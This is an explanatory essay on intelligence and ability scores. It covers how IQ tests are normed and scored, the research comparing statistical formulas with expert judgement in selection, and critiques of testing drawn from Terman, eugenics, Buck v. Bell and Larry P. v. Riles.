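# Do Intelligence Scores and Algorithms Displace Human Judgement in Decisions About People?

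## How a test score becomes a decision about a person

An ability score is a number meant to show how a person's intelligence or mental ability compares with other people's. The best known is the intelligence quotient, or IQ, but aptitude tests for jobs and university places also produce ability scores. Schools use these scores to choose pupils for special classes and gifted programmes, some employers use them to screen applicants, and US courts weigh them when a prisoner facing execution claims an intellectual disability. Software now scores many of these tests and also generates other scores from CVs, recorded interviews or games.

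Writers disagree about what happens to human judgement once such a score exists. Some think the score should determine the decision, because people judge less well. Some think ability scores present social ranking as measurement. Others hold that institutions owe people human judgement even when a score is accurate. Still others reply that people continue to make the decisions and consider the score along with other things. These positions all depend on what a score is and how it enters a decision.

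### From Binet's scale to the job test

In the late nineteenth century, the English scientist Francis Galton tried to measure intelligence through reaction times and other physical and sensory qualities. He had little success, as the psychologist Con Stough recounts in the World Economic Forum's *How has intelligence testing changed throughout history?*, but he left later researchers his statistical methods.

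The psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon produced the first modern intelligence test in Paris in 1905, when the French authorities wanted a way to pick out schoolchildren who needed special classes. According to the philosopher Gökhan Akbay's *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, they wrote tasks for each age, tried them on children, compared the results with outside evidence such as teachers' assessments, changed whatever did not fit and tried again. Akbay is a severe critic of the field and thinks its way of refining tests is circular, but he bases his account of the early scales largely on what their makers published.

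In 1908 Binet and Simon still expected the examiner to observe, interpret and judge as well as add up marks. But they also wanted different examiners to reach the same result, and the 1908 and 1911 revisions of the test left the examiner steadily less room for judgement. In the 1908 text they already imagined a better organised society in which everyone would work according to "known aptitudes".

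The German psychologist William Stern introduced the intelligence quotient. He divided a child's mental age (the age whose typical performance the child matched) by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical eight-year-old scored 80. At Stanford University, Lewis Terman adapted Binet's scale for American use and published it in 1916 as the Stanford-Binet. He and a colleague had tested almost 2,300 children. He left out those born abroad and based his statistics on 905 children, most of them white, middle-class Californians.

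In the First World War, the US Army gave recruits a written test, Army Alpha, and gave men who could not read a test of non-verbal puzzles, Army Beta. It used the results to select officers, among other purposes. David Wechsler, chief psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, later drew much of his 1939 intelligence scale from the Army tests, and today's Wechsler tests descend from that scale. Schools and employers adopted mental tests to place pupils and workers, and campaigners for immigration control and forced sterilisation used the results for their own purposes. Many American university applicants came to sit the SAT, an admissions test whose results correlate highly with IQ.

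Some of this has since been reversed. Akbay reports that most US colleges have made admissions tests optional, and that psychologists now use IQ tests to diagnose learning disabilities and identify gifted children, but no longer to rank people in the normal range. Some companies give aptitude tests for particular jobs, but US employers don't typically require a general intelligence test.

### How answers turn into a number

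An IQ test is a collection of short tasks. Examples in the American Psychological Association's (2025) brief to the US Supreme Court include defining words, rotating an image in the mind, recalling a story, grouping objects by what they have in common, and copying a geometric pattern. Psychologists have identified about 90 narrow abilities of this kind and group them into eight broad domains, such as working memory and processing speed. A comprehensive test samples at least three of these domains with six or more subtests, each a set of items of one type. A psychologist gives the test to one person at a time.

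The raw score, which is the number of correct answers, means little by itself. Test makers first standardise the test by fixing how examiners give and mark it. They then norm it. *Measures of Intelligence*, from the free textbook publisher OpenStax, explains that norming means giving the test to a large group so that later results can be compared with the group's. Pearson, which sells the current Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-5), says in its *WAIS-5 Overview Brochure* that the test was normed in 2023 and 2024 on a sample that matches the US census on five demographic variables.

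Last, test makers put the results on a common scale. They give the average performance in the norm group a score of 100 and set the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average, at 15 points. On a bell curve, a symmetrical distribution with most people near the middle and few at the ends, those two numbers determine what share of people fall below any given score. A score of 70 is two standard deviations below the average, since (70 − 100) / 15 = −2, and about 2.3% of people on the curve, or roughly one in 44, score lower.

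| Score | Distance from the mean | Share of people below |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2 standard deviations below | 2.3% |
| 85 | 1 standard deviation below | 15.9% |
| 100 | none | 50% |
| 115 | 1 standard deviation above | 84.1% |
| 130 | 2 standard deviations above | 97.7% |

The publisher's sample report, Pearson's *WAIS-5 Score Report with Demographically Referenced Scores* (2024), shows the steps for an imaginary woman of 70 with 16 years of education. Her 38 raw points on Vocabulary convert to a scaled score of 14, where 10 is average for her age. Her 15 raw points on Block Design, a task of copying patterns with blocks, convert to 6. Her scaled scores on seven subtests add up to 64, which converts to an IQ of 94. That puts her at the 34th percentile, meaning that about a third of people her age would score lower.

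The same answers can produce different scores depending on the comparison group. The woman's 15 raw points on a pattern-completion subtest earn her a score of 11, a little above average for her age, but only 8 when she is compared with adults aged 20 to 34. When Pearson takes her education into account, her overall result drops from the 34th percentile to the 21st, and its label changes from "Average" to "Below average". The overall result also combines very uneven scores, 114 on verbal comprehension and 79 on visual-spatial tasks. At most 2% of people at her level show a gap that wide.

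The bell curve also results partly from the test makers' choices. Terman got a nearly normal distribution in 1916 by choosing which items to keep, and the psychologist Quinn McNemar pointed out in 1942 that a different mix of easy and hard items would have given a different curve. Terman conceded in 1937 that he had to assume the shape to build a scale with equal units. Akbay notes that Wechsler's 1958 results leaned towards the low end, though Wechsler judged the departure too small to matter in practice. The 2.3% figure describes the ideal curve, so a real population may differ somewhat at the edges. An IQ is therefore a rank expressed in points, and nobody has shown that the step from 70 to 80 covers the same amount of ability as the step from 100 to 110.

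Wechsler had a practical reason for preferring ranks to Stern's quotient, which could change even when a child's standing among children of the same age did not. By Stern's formula, a child who stayed two standard deviations below average scored 76 at six, 81 at ten and 84 at fourteen. Counting in standard deviations removed this drift and let psychologists score adults, for whom "mental age" makes little sense.

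### What a score can and cannot carry

The usual reason for adding vocabulary and block-pattern scores together is the general intelligence factor, or *g*. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. He proposed that one general ability contributed to performance in all of them. Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of his work, gives each test a loading, which is its correlation with the common factor. If two tests shared only this factor, their correlation would equal the product of their loadings. In Spearman's figures, mathematics has a loading of 0.75 and music 0.65, which predicts a correlation of 0.49, and the observed correlation was 0.51. The fit is good, but it does not prove that *g* is a single mental ability. Godfrey Thomson,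 a contemporary of Spearman, showed that the same pattern could arise if each test drew on an overlapping sample of many separate abilities.

Reliability is the consistency of a test's scores. It runs from 0 to 1, and a reliability of 0.96 means that 96% of the variation in scores reflects stable differences between people and 4% reflects chance, such as a bad night's sleep or a lucky guess. Chance matters more when judging a single person than a group. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a person's observed score and the average that person would get over many repeated tests. It equals the standard deviation times the square root of (1 − reliability), so a test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.96 has a standard error of 15 × √0.04 = 3 points. Pearson reports that figure for the whole WAIS-5. For the processing-speed part it reports 5.61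 points, which implies a reliability of about 0.86.

Psychologists therefore report a range. One standard error on either side of the score gives a 68% interval, and 1.96 standard errors give a 95% interval, which the American Psychological Association recommends for important diagnoses. On most IQ tests, the 95% interval extends about five points each way, so a score of 74 gives a range of 69 to 79. The association had a reason to stress these margins, because it filed its brief in support of a prisoner whose case depended on them, but the publisher's sample shows an equally wide range, 89 to 99 around a score of 94.

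The standard error accounts for variation across repeated sittings of one test, but not for differences between tests. The association cites a study of adolescent offenders in which some individuals scored 50 to 63 points apart on a brief intelligence test and a full Wechsler test. These cases are extreme, but they are a reason for caution when an employer converts a score on a twelve-minute quiz to the IQ scale and treats it as though a psychologist had given the test.

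A test can be highly reliable and still predict nothing of interest. The validity coefficient is the correlation between test scores and the outcome they are meant to predict, such as a supervisor's rating after a year. If it is 0.30, applicants who score 115, one standard deviation above average, will on average perform 0.3 standard deviations above average at work. About 60% of the applicants in the top half on the test will be in the top half at work, compared with 50% of applicants picked at random. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variation in performance that is associated with test scores, here 9%. Someone who wants to make the test look weak will quote the 9%, but an employer who hires thousands of people may find it well worth having ten more top-half workers in every hundred.

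The cut-off is the score at which the decision changes. With a cut-off of 110, a person who scores 110 goes through and a person who scores 109 does not, even though the standard error is three points. An applicant whose average over many sittings would be 107 will still reach 110 by luck about one time in six. Terman found that scores are distributed continuously, with no natural break between the bright and the dull, so people have to choose where to put a cut-off. The best-known example is the score of 70 in American capital cases. In the Supreme Court case *Hamm v. Smith*, the prisoner had a score of 72, which the test's administrator took to mean anything from 69 to 75.

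### Three kinds of score

All of this describes standardised ability tests, where the person knows she is being tested and everyone faces the same items under the same conditions. A sociological article on selection, *The displacement of reality tests*, classes examinations and driving tests as "performance tests", in which the evaluators may consider only what the candidate does on the day. It contrasts them with the application form, where an office applies fixed thresholds to facts such as income or number of children, and any applicant who knows the criteria can work out why she got her result.

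An inferred score is a number that software derives from a CV, a game, an interview or a piece of writing. A developer typically gathers records of past applicants or employees, attaches an outcome to each, such as a manager's rating or whether the firm made an offer, and fits a model that predicts the outcome from the record. The model then scores new applicants from their records. Calling that score "ability" or "job fit" requires separate evidence, because a model trained on job offers, for example, predicts which applicants past recruiters would have chosen.

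*The displacement of reality tests* describes the spread of machine learning, the family of techniques behind such models, as a response to old complaints that exams and forms were too crude to do justice to individuals. The newer systems use far more data about each candidate, much of it from private firms and not certified by any public institution. They also combine the data in ways that make it hard to explain a result from the inputs. The argument is conceptual, and the article does not try to count how many employers have moved to these systems or test whether their choices have improved.

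Some other scores have the same statistical form as an ability score but do not measure ability. A reoffending-risk score uses facts such as age and previous convictions to estimate the chance that a defendant will commit another offence. It can have a validity coefficient and a cut-off, and a judge may see it before ruling. Credit scores and fraud flags also measure risk rather than intelligence, as do many of the automated systems that governments and companies use on people. Evidence about these systems applies to ability scores only by analogy. The analogy is useful for questions such as how an official reacts to a number on a screen or who is accountable for a mistake, but a study of reoffending scores is not evidence about whether IQ predicts performance at work.

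### Displacement in one hiring decision

Displacement here means the loss of human judgement in a decision. It can happen when a score replaces that judgement, when people defer to the score, or when the judgement moves to those who design the score. An invented case shows how these differ in practice.

A freight company has 20 posts for trainee dispatchers and 400 applicants. All of them take an online reasoning test scored on the IQ scale, and the company sets the cut-off at 110. One applicant, Dana, scores 107. She has run the night desk at a smaller depot for six years, and her old manager recommends her warmly.

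Suppose first that software rejects everyone below 110 overnight. The company is using a statistical rule, a fixed formula that turns information about a person into a prediction or decision. A clerk with a printed list could apply it equally well. The score has replaced judgement, because nobody opens Dana's file to weigh her six years against her missing three points.

Now suppose that the software rejects no one. A hiring manager reads every file and is free to use holistic judgement, which means weighing all the evidence in a case without a fixed formula. Dana's file includes her score and a red flag. He would have interviewed her because of her experience, but he sees the flag, assumes that the test has detected something he missed, and turns her down. Psychologists use the term automation bias for this tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. The manager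 formally made the decision. To find out how much the score influenced it, somebody would have to compare the decisions managers make with and without the score.

In a third version the manager is stubborn and treats the flag as one opinion among several, but other people still settled a good part of Dana's case before she applied. The test's developers chose abstract puzzles over, say, a telephone call with an angry driver, and they chose the norm group that gave her answers a score of 107. The personnel director chose 110 as the cutoff because about a quarter of people score above it, and the company can interview at most a quarter of its 400 applicants. These were judgements about applicants in general, and perhaps sensible ones, but the manager may not know that anyone made them.

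A real company could easily do all of this at once, with an automatic rule for the lowest scores and flags for the middle, both based on a developer's assumptions. It could also use the same test and displace very little human judgement, if the manager read the 107 alongside the reference and called Dana in. Losing human judgement doesn't always hurt the applicant. Deciding alone, the manager might have turned Dana down for her accent, while an overnight rule with a cut-off of 105 would have given her the interview.

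## The case for letting scores decide

People who want scores to decide usually begin with the poor record of human judgement. Psychologists have compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas for almost a century, and the formulas have mostly done as well or better. The argument depends on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a statistical rule combines the facts about a person better than an expert does, and the second is that an ability score should carry a lot of weight among those facts.

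### Meehl's question

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the research back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts, such as the type of crime, the person's age and the number of earlier offences, and simply counted how many were good or bad signs for success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

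Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 studies in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) that compared formulas with holistic judgement, such as a counsellor's or a parole board's, which he called clinical prediction. He scored one study in the clinicians' favour, but its statistics turned out to contain an error. In all the others the formula did at least as well. One of them, from 1943, compared forecasts of college freshmen's grades. The counsellors had each student's aptitude score and school record, several more tests, an eight-page personal form and an interview. The formula used only the aptitude score and the school record, and it matched the counsellors' forecasts for women and beat them for men.

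Meehl asked how to combine evidence once it has been gathered, not whether test scores are better evidence than interviews or impressions. An expert's impression can go into a formula like any other evidence. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, the formula added up 30 ratings from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, some of them as speculative as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" character. It still identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatrists, forecasting in conference, identified 52%.

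### How crude a formula can be

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, wanted to know how good the formula has to be. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, worked with linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is one fact about the person, expressed as a distance from the average so that test points and grades can be compared. In a "proper" model, a statistician picks the weights that best fit past outcomes. In an "improper" model, the weights are all equal or come from somewhere else, such as a hunch.

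Dawes tried both kinds of model on graduate students in psychology at Oregon, using an admissions test, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how the faculty would later rate 111 of them. The proper model's predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the faculty ratings, and equal weights had one of 0.48. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of only 0.19, but Dawes could use just 23 students for that figure, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.24 and 0.56. A larger comparison at the University of Illinois is more convincing. Eighty graduate students each predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures, with an average correlation of 0.33. Equal weights had a correlation of 0.60, and none of the 80 students did better.

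Dawes's most memorable formula takes the number of times a couple has sex and subtracts the number of times they argue. In a study of 42 couples, 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Harford (2026) retells the story in *The surprising power of simple predictions* and repeats Dawes's warning that the counting can itself affect how people feel about the relationship, as with one woman who added up her totals and decided to divorce.

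The exact weights matter so little because different weightings of the same facts mostly agree. If one formula counts the first of two unrelated facts double and another counts the second double, their results still correlate at (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (1² + 2²) = 0.80. But Grove and Meehl report that fitted weights gave the best results across the whole literature and that plain sums of raw scores did less well. Adding a raw test score of 750 to a grade average of 3.3, for example, leaves the grades with almost no effect on the total.

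In the Oregon results, the correlation was roughly 0.4 for the formula and 0.2 for the committee. A dean who saw them remarked, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and that nobody had shown the other 84% to be predictable. He also thought the choice was a moral one, and wrote that using any method but the most accurate "is cheating the people we serve". Undergraduate grades sum up three and a half years of work, and he considered it conceited to believe that half an hour of conversation could reveal more.

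### What the pooled studies found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the results of 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The studies made 617 comparisons, on matters from medical diagnosis and bankruptcy to parole and success in training. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. To be included, a study had to apply both methods to the same people. The expert also had to have at least the facts that the formula used, and in most of the studies the expert had more.

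Grove and Meehl counted a win only where the gap was about as large as 60% correct against 50%. By that standard, the formulas won 64 of the 136 studies, the experts won eight, and 64 were ties. The eight had nothing obvious in common, such as a field or profession, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and the experts' extra information. Meehl gave the experts' share as "not more than 5 percent" in a preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Eight in 136 is nearer 6%, and a critic could fairly add that experts won or tied in just over half the studies. Grove and Meehl award ties to the formula because it usually costs less, which makes sense for an office with thousands of files, but less so where experts have to collect the facts anyway.

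Much of that pool was medical or psychiatric. In 2013, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, looked at hiring and education alone, with 25 samples from 17 studies. The experts knew the jobs and organisations concerned. The average correlations with later outcomes were:

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
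| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Kuncel and colleagues describe the result for job performance as an improvement of more than 50%. That is correct for the correlation, but the difference in who gets hired is smaller. If an employer hires the top-rated half of applicants, 64 or 65 of every 100 chosen by formula will be in the top half for job performance, compared with 59 of every 100 chosen by experts. The formulas also lost their advantage for two of the five outcomes under a stricter estimate of how they would do with new applicants. Experts did better in one sample, a 1964 study of 38 students, where faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with the outcome and the formula 0.54. The faculty had seen one more measure of achievement than the formula used.

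Many of the winning formulas used interview ratings and job-simulation marks that people had to supply. The table therefore compares two ways of combining the evidence. It does not support scrapping the interview and keeping only an IQ score.

### Why a rule can beat the expert behind it

A formula can predict outcomes better than the experts who supply its inputs. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features they had coded did.

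A statistician can even build the formula out of an expert's own past judgements, by working out how much weight she gives each fact on average. It will usually predict better than she does. That happened with all 80 of the Illinois judges, and with 26 of 29 clinical psychologists who diagnosed patients from a questionnaire. Kuncel and colleagues explain this by inconsistency: a judge gives the same fact more weight for one candidate than for the next. If those departures reflected real insight, they would improve her forecasts, but research has found next to no predictive value in them. They then work like random error, and

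judge's validity = validity of her average policy × her consistency

Consistency here means the correlation between a judge's actual judgements and those her average policy would have produced. At Illinois the judges averaged 0.33 and the formulas built from their judgements averaged 0.50, which implies a consistency of about 0.66.

Suppose Dana, the applicant from the freight company, reaches the final three with Owen and Ruth. Each has marks out of ten for a reasoning test, a work record and a structured interview. One interviewer trusts tests and counts the test mark three times. Another trusts experience and counts the work record three times. The formula counts each mark once and adds them up.

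| | Test | Record | Interview | First interviewer | Second interviewer | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5 | 9 | 7 | 31 | 39 | 21 |
| Owen | 9 | 4 | 6 | 37 | 27 | 19 |
| Ruth | 7 | 7 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 18 |

The first interviewer ranks them Owen, Ruth, Dana, and the second ranks them Dana, Ruth, Owen. The formula gives Dana, Owen, Ruth no matter who does the sum. The interviewers may also change their minds from day to day. If the second one has just dismissed somebody with an excellent work record, he may count the test three times, and Dana would drop from first to last although nothing about her has changed.

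A rule can be consistent and still be wrong. A formula that tripled the test mark would put Owen first every time, even if the test had no bearing on dispatching lorries. The rule must use relevant facts that point in the right direction, and Dawes relies on people to supply them. He found that random weights did about as well as weights taken from judges (0.51 and 0.50 at Illinois), provided that each fact counted in the right direction. He concluded that the human contribution is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". His scheme therefore moves judgement to the people who design the formula.

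### The broken leg

A common objection is that statistics describe groups, while the decision concerns one person. Grove and Meehl reply with a thought experiment in which a dictator makes a prisoner play Russian roulette but lets him choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and one with five. The prisoner is unique and will pull the trigger only once, but he would be foolish to ignore the odds. They admit a real difficulty remains, because the odds depend on the comparison group. Dana's estimated chances differ depending on whether the company compares her with all applicants or only with those who have run a night desk.

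Meehl himself supplied a better objection in 1954. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula, because the broken leg is certain, almost settles the question, and is too rare for anyone to have included it in the formula.

Dana's six years of experience do not meet that description, because many applicants have experience and the company could score it for all of them. A server log showing that the test site froze for ten of her thirty minutes would count as a broken leg, and a manager who saw it would be right to disregard her score of 107.

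Defenders of formulas accept the exception but reply that people claim it far too often. In a 1989 review in *Science*, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. Suppose a formula makes the right yes-or-no decision for 80 of every 100 applicants, and a manager reverses 20 of its decisions. If he picks them no better than chance, he will on average reverse 16 right decisions and four wrong ones, and the total falls from 80 to 68. He improves on the formula only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases he reverses, although it is wrong in only a fifth of cases overall.

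The pooled studies support the same conclusion. Most of the experts in them knew things that the formula did not, so they could have spotted exceptions such as a broken leg, yet they did better than the formula in only eight of 136 studies. But experts in these studies typically made their own forecasts rather than correcting the formula's, and a few cases where an expert's judgement was far better would barely change an average over many ordinary ones. The evidence therefore counts against overruling the formula often, but gives no reason to ignore information like the server log.

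Dawes also argues that exceptions can be unfair, because a committee that admits someone with a low score for a special talent turns away someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. He suggests that clinicians write down their predictions in advance and check them later. An employer could do the same with exceptions to the score, asking the manager to name the deciding fact each time and comparing the results after a year.

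If a job changes in a way the formula doesn't account for, its predictions could be wrong for every applicant. Kuncel and colleagues found no research in which a formula had failed for this reason, and they expect a formula to keep working unless something that used to count in applicants' favour starts to count against them. But their literature search ended in 2008, so it can't show whether formulas still work for jobs that have changed since.

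### Why ability scores in particular

The case so far does not depend on intelligence scores, since a formula could use grades and work samples alone. David Lubinski, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, does single out intelligence. In a 2025 article, *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection*, he writes that the two most robust findings in applied psychology are that general intelligence influences learning and work, and that statistical prediction is better than clinical prediction. Once experts have identified the best predictors, he writes, it is time for "statistical estimation not clinical conjecture".

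Much of Lubinski's evidence concerns how fast people learn. A 1928 study followed two groups of eight-year-olds, one with IQs around 145 and the other around 165, and controlled for ethnicity, sex and social background. By age 11, the higher-IQ group had learned markedly more. Twelve-year-olds who do as well on the SAT as the average college-bound school leaver can complete a full high-school course in three weeks. In Lubinski's view, schools treat children as individuals when they measure their abilities instead of sorting them by age as if they were interchangeable.

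Lubinski also sees tests as a protection against prejudice. In the 1920s Harvard's president, Abbott Lawrence Lowell, designed an admissions policy to limit the number of Jewish students. Lubinski credits Henry Chauncey, a Harvard admissions officer of the 1930s who looked for able students from poor families, with helping to correct that policy. He compares giving up valid tests to breaking the thermometers in a pandemic, and he accuses several major universities of abandoning both tests and statistical prediction without evidence.

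Lubinski's article is a commentary, first drafted as the foreword to a book he admires, and it presents no new data. The learning studies show that scores predict how much people will learn, but they do not compare a class admitted by score with a class chosen by people who could see the scores. Researchers still dispute how well ability scores predict performance at work. Lubinski grants that valid tests reveal differences between demographic groups and that findings alone do not determine policy.

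In *The Bell Curve* (1994), the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray claimed that over the twentieth century American universities and employers had come to sort people by intelligence far more thoroughly than before. By their account, the average Harvard freshman of 1952 would have been in the bottom tenth of the class that entered in 1960. They argued that an intelligence test predicts performance at work better than an interview, references or a college transcript does, and that legal limits on such tests cost the economy billions of dollars. They also discussed average differences between ethnic groups, and thought it likely that genes played some part in these differences. Those chapters drew the fiercest criticism.

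Herrnstein and Murray saw dangers as well as benefits in the sorting. They feared that a "cognitive elite" would live, work and marry among its own kind, merge with the rich and lose touch with everyone else, while people with low scores lost both useful work and standing. They thought the elite might eventually pay for a "custodial state" to look after and supervise a permanent underclass. Because they believed intelligence was hard to raise, they hoped that simpler rules and stronger neighbourhoods would help people of any ability find a valued place.

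They fear a harm that comparisons of accuracy leave out. A company that hires by formula may well get better dispatchers, but if every company uses much the same formula, they will all turn away the same people, including some whom a few inconsistent managers would have hired.

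## The case that ability scores present social ranking as measurement

Some writers argue that ability scores rank people by standards that a society's dominant groups already held, and that putting the ranking in numbers makes it look like a discovery about nature. They ask why college grades matter so much, and why a test includes vocabulary questions but nothing on handling angry customers. Researchers who compare formulas with experts can leave those questions aside, because they have to accept some outcome as worth predicting. If that outcome is college grades, a test that predicts grades counts as accurate.

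The classic statement of this case is *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) by the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Gould argued that extracting a single statistical factor from test results does not justify treating intelligence as a single thing in the brain. He also objected to using intelligence scores "to rank people in a single series of worthiness", in which disadvantaged groups invariably came out at the bottom. The philosopher Stephen Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, quotes that passage and asks what people have used the idea of intelligence for. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, compare IQ tests with benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers rank AI systems. Together these works connect the meaning of "intelligence" to decisions such as which class to place a child in.

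### From a term of praise to a place in a class

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. Calling someone open-minded describes how she tends to react to new evidence and also expresses approval of that tendency, whereas calling her tall only describes her. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, think "intelligent" is thick in the same way as "open-minded".

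Cave traces where the approval came from. Aristotle argued that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans valued piety above mental ability and justified rule by birth or divine right. From the seventeenth century, republicans appealed to differences of intellect to argue for replacing hereditary rulers with a "natural aristocracy" of talent, and colonial powers appealed to them to justify conquest. By the time Galton and his successors tried to measure intelligence, the word already implied a claim to authority.

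Test designers have to decide which abilities a test will cover. Cultures differ about what counts as intelligent, and so do experts within one culture. Binet chose tasks that resembled schoolwork, and later tests kept many of them. Some psychologists hope to avoid the choice by defining intelligence as *g*. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that *g* covers only the most general ability, so researchers still have to choose the narrower ones. Akbay adds that the factors found by factor analysis depend on which tests are included, and that researchers name the factors by looking at the questions.

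Terman's handling of sex differences is a clear example of such a choice. In his 1916 sample, girls did slightly better than boys before the age of 14 and slightly worse afterwards. When he and his colleague Maud Merrill revised the test in 1937, they treated the difference as a fault and removed items that were less "fair" to one sex. According to testimony in a California lawsuit of the 1970s, no test company had ever tried to do the same for race. Whether or not the gap between Black and white children came from the items, the test makers had to decide which group differences to correct, and they could not settle that from the scores.

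Critics next argue that people take the resulting rank for a natural fact, and their example is again Terman. The older test of "feeble-mindedness", the period's term for intellectual disability, was whether a person could manage in society. Terman found this too dependent on custom and replaced it with a score of about 68. To check the new line, he noted that skilled professionals mostly scored above it and that unskilled workers fell below it more often. He then used the test to explain the same social order he had used to confirm it, writing of boys bound for manual labour that "the tests have told the truth".

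A psychologist could avoid this problem by giving up the everyday meaning of "intelligence". In 1923 Edwin Boring proposed that the word should mean only what the tests test. By that definition, someone who solves problems slowly but surely would be less intelligent. Few people kept to this narrow meaning, which gives a school little reason to put a child in a separate class because of a low score.

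Finally, institutions allocate teaching, jobs and liberty by rank, and the results can appear to confirm the ranking. If a school gives children with low scores less teaching, they will learn less, and their later results will make the first scores look like good predictions. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li call this path dependence. The same can happen if a teacher expects little of Black pupils and they lose heart.

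### What the scores did in immigration, institutions and sterilisation

Ability scores played different roles in immigration law, asylums and forced sterilisation, though critics often list the three together. The US Army tested 1.75 million men during the First World War. Carl Brigham, a psychologist at Princeton, used the results in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) to rank "Nordic" Americans highest and Black Americans lowest, with southern and central Europeans in between but nearer the bottom. A year later, Congress passed the Johnson-Reed Act, which sharply restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe.

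Cave holds that Brigham's book contributed to the stricter laws, but he does not trace its influence through the debates in Congress, where members had other reasons to want fewer immigrants. The act set quotas by country, so officials did not admit or refuse individuals based on their IQ scores. Any influence the scores had was as an argument about whole peoples. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

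Brigham also created the first SAT. Cave says Brigham designed it to keep the leading universities predominantly white as immigration rose. Lubinski, the psychologist who defends selection by test, sees tests as a protection against that sort of admissions policy. The two accounts are compatible, since one university can use a test to exclude people while another uses it to find able students it would have missed.

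Individual scores did matter in special classes and institutions. Henry Goddard, who translated Binet's scale into English, doubted it until he saw that its results matched the opinions of his assistants at a New Jersey institution for "feeble-minded" children. Terman predicted in 1916 that tests would bring tens of thousands of people with IQs between 70 and 80 under society's "surveillance and protection" and so reduce how many children they had. In 1921 California's superintendent of public instruction cited a survey by Terman, estimated that about 9,000 of the state's pupils were feeble-minded, and proposed sending the hopeless cases to institutions. A state survey in 1927 counted some 10,000 schoolchildren with IQs below 80, of whom 5,322 were in special schools or classes. A low score evidently made separation much more likely, but nearly half of these children were not separated.

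*Buck v. Bell* (1927), the sterilisation case, fits the argument less well than its fame suggests. With one justice dissenting, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a 1924 Virginia law that allowed the heads of certain state institutions to have inmates sterilised for hereditary "insanity or imbecility". The state had committed Carrie Buck, 18 at the time of her trial, to its Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote of Buck, her mother and her small daughter, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." The superintendent had to petition a board, and Buck could appeal to the courts. Holmes found this procedure careful and the law's purpose sound.

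The opinion in Buck v. Bell does not mention a test score. Holmes relied on the lower court's findings and on "months of observation", that is, on the judgement of officials. The testing movement had done much to spread the belief that feeble-mindedness was a fixed, inherited condition that experts could recognise, and the ruling depends on that belief. But physicians used the term "imbecile" before Binet made his scale, and judging by the opinion, Virginia could have sterilised Buck without a test.

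### *Larry P. v. Riles*

The strongest evidence for the critics comes from California's classes for the "educable mentally retarded", or EMR. When enrolment peaked in 1968–69, EMR classes had about 58,000 pupils. About 27% of them were Black, compared with 9% of all pupils in the state. In 1971 Black children from San Francisco sued over their placement in these classes, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided for them in *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979).

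The classes were for children the state thought incapable of ordinary lessons, and the official aims were "social adjustment" and "economic usefulness". In a handbook, the state warned teachers not to make reading a goal in itself. In Riverside, fewer than one in five of the children ever returned to a regular classroom. A child who could have managed ordinary lessons would fall further behind each year, and her poor reading would then seem to justify placing her there.

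Case files suggest that the IQ score decided the outcome, even though California law also required a full psychological examination and an estimate of how the child coped with everyday life. An official from Los Angeles testified that psychologists spent eight to ten hours on each case. In a sample of 47 files from San Francisco, however, 46 contained an IQ score, 35 a developmental history and only 23 a request for information about everyday behaviour. A former director of special education in Berkeley testified that the score was the main factor and that educators felt there was "a magic" in the number. The law also favoured the score, because the other evidence had only to "substantiate" a low one.

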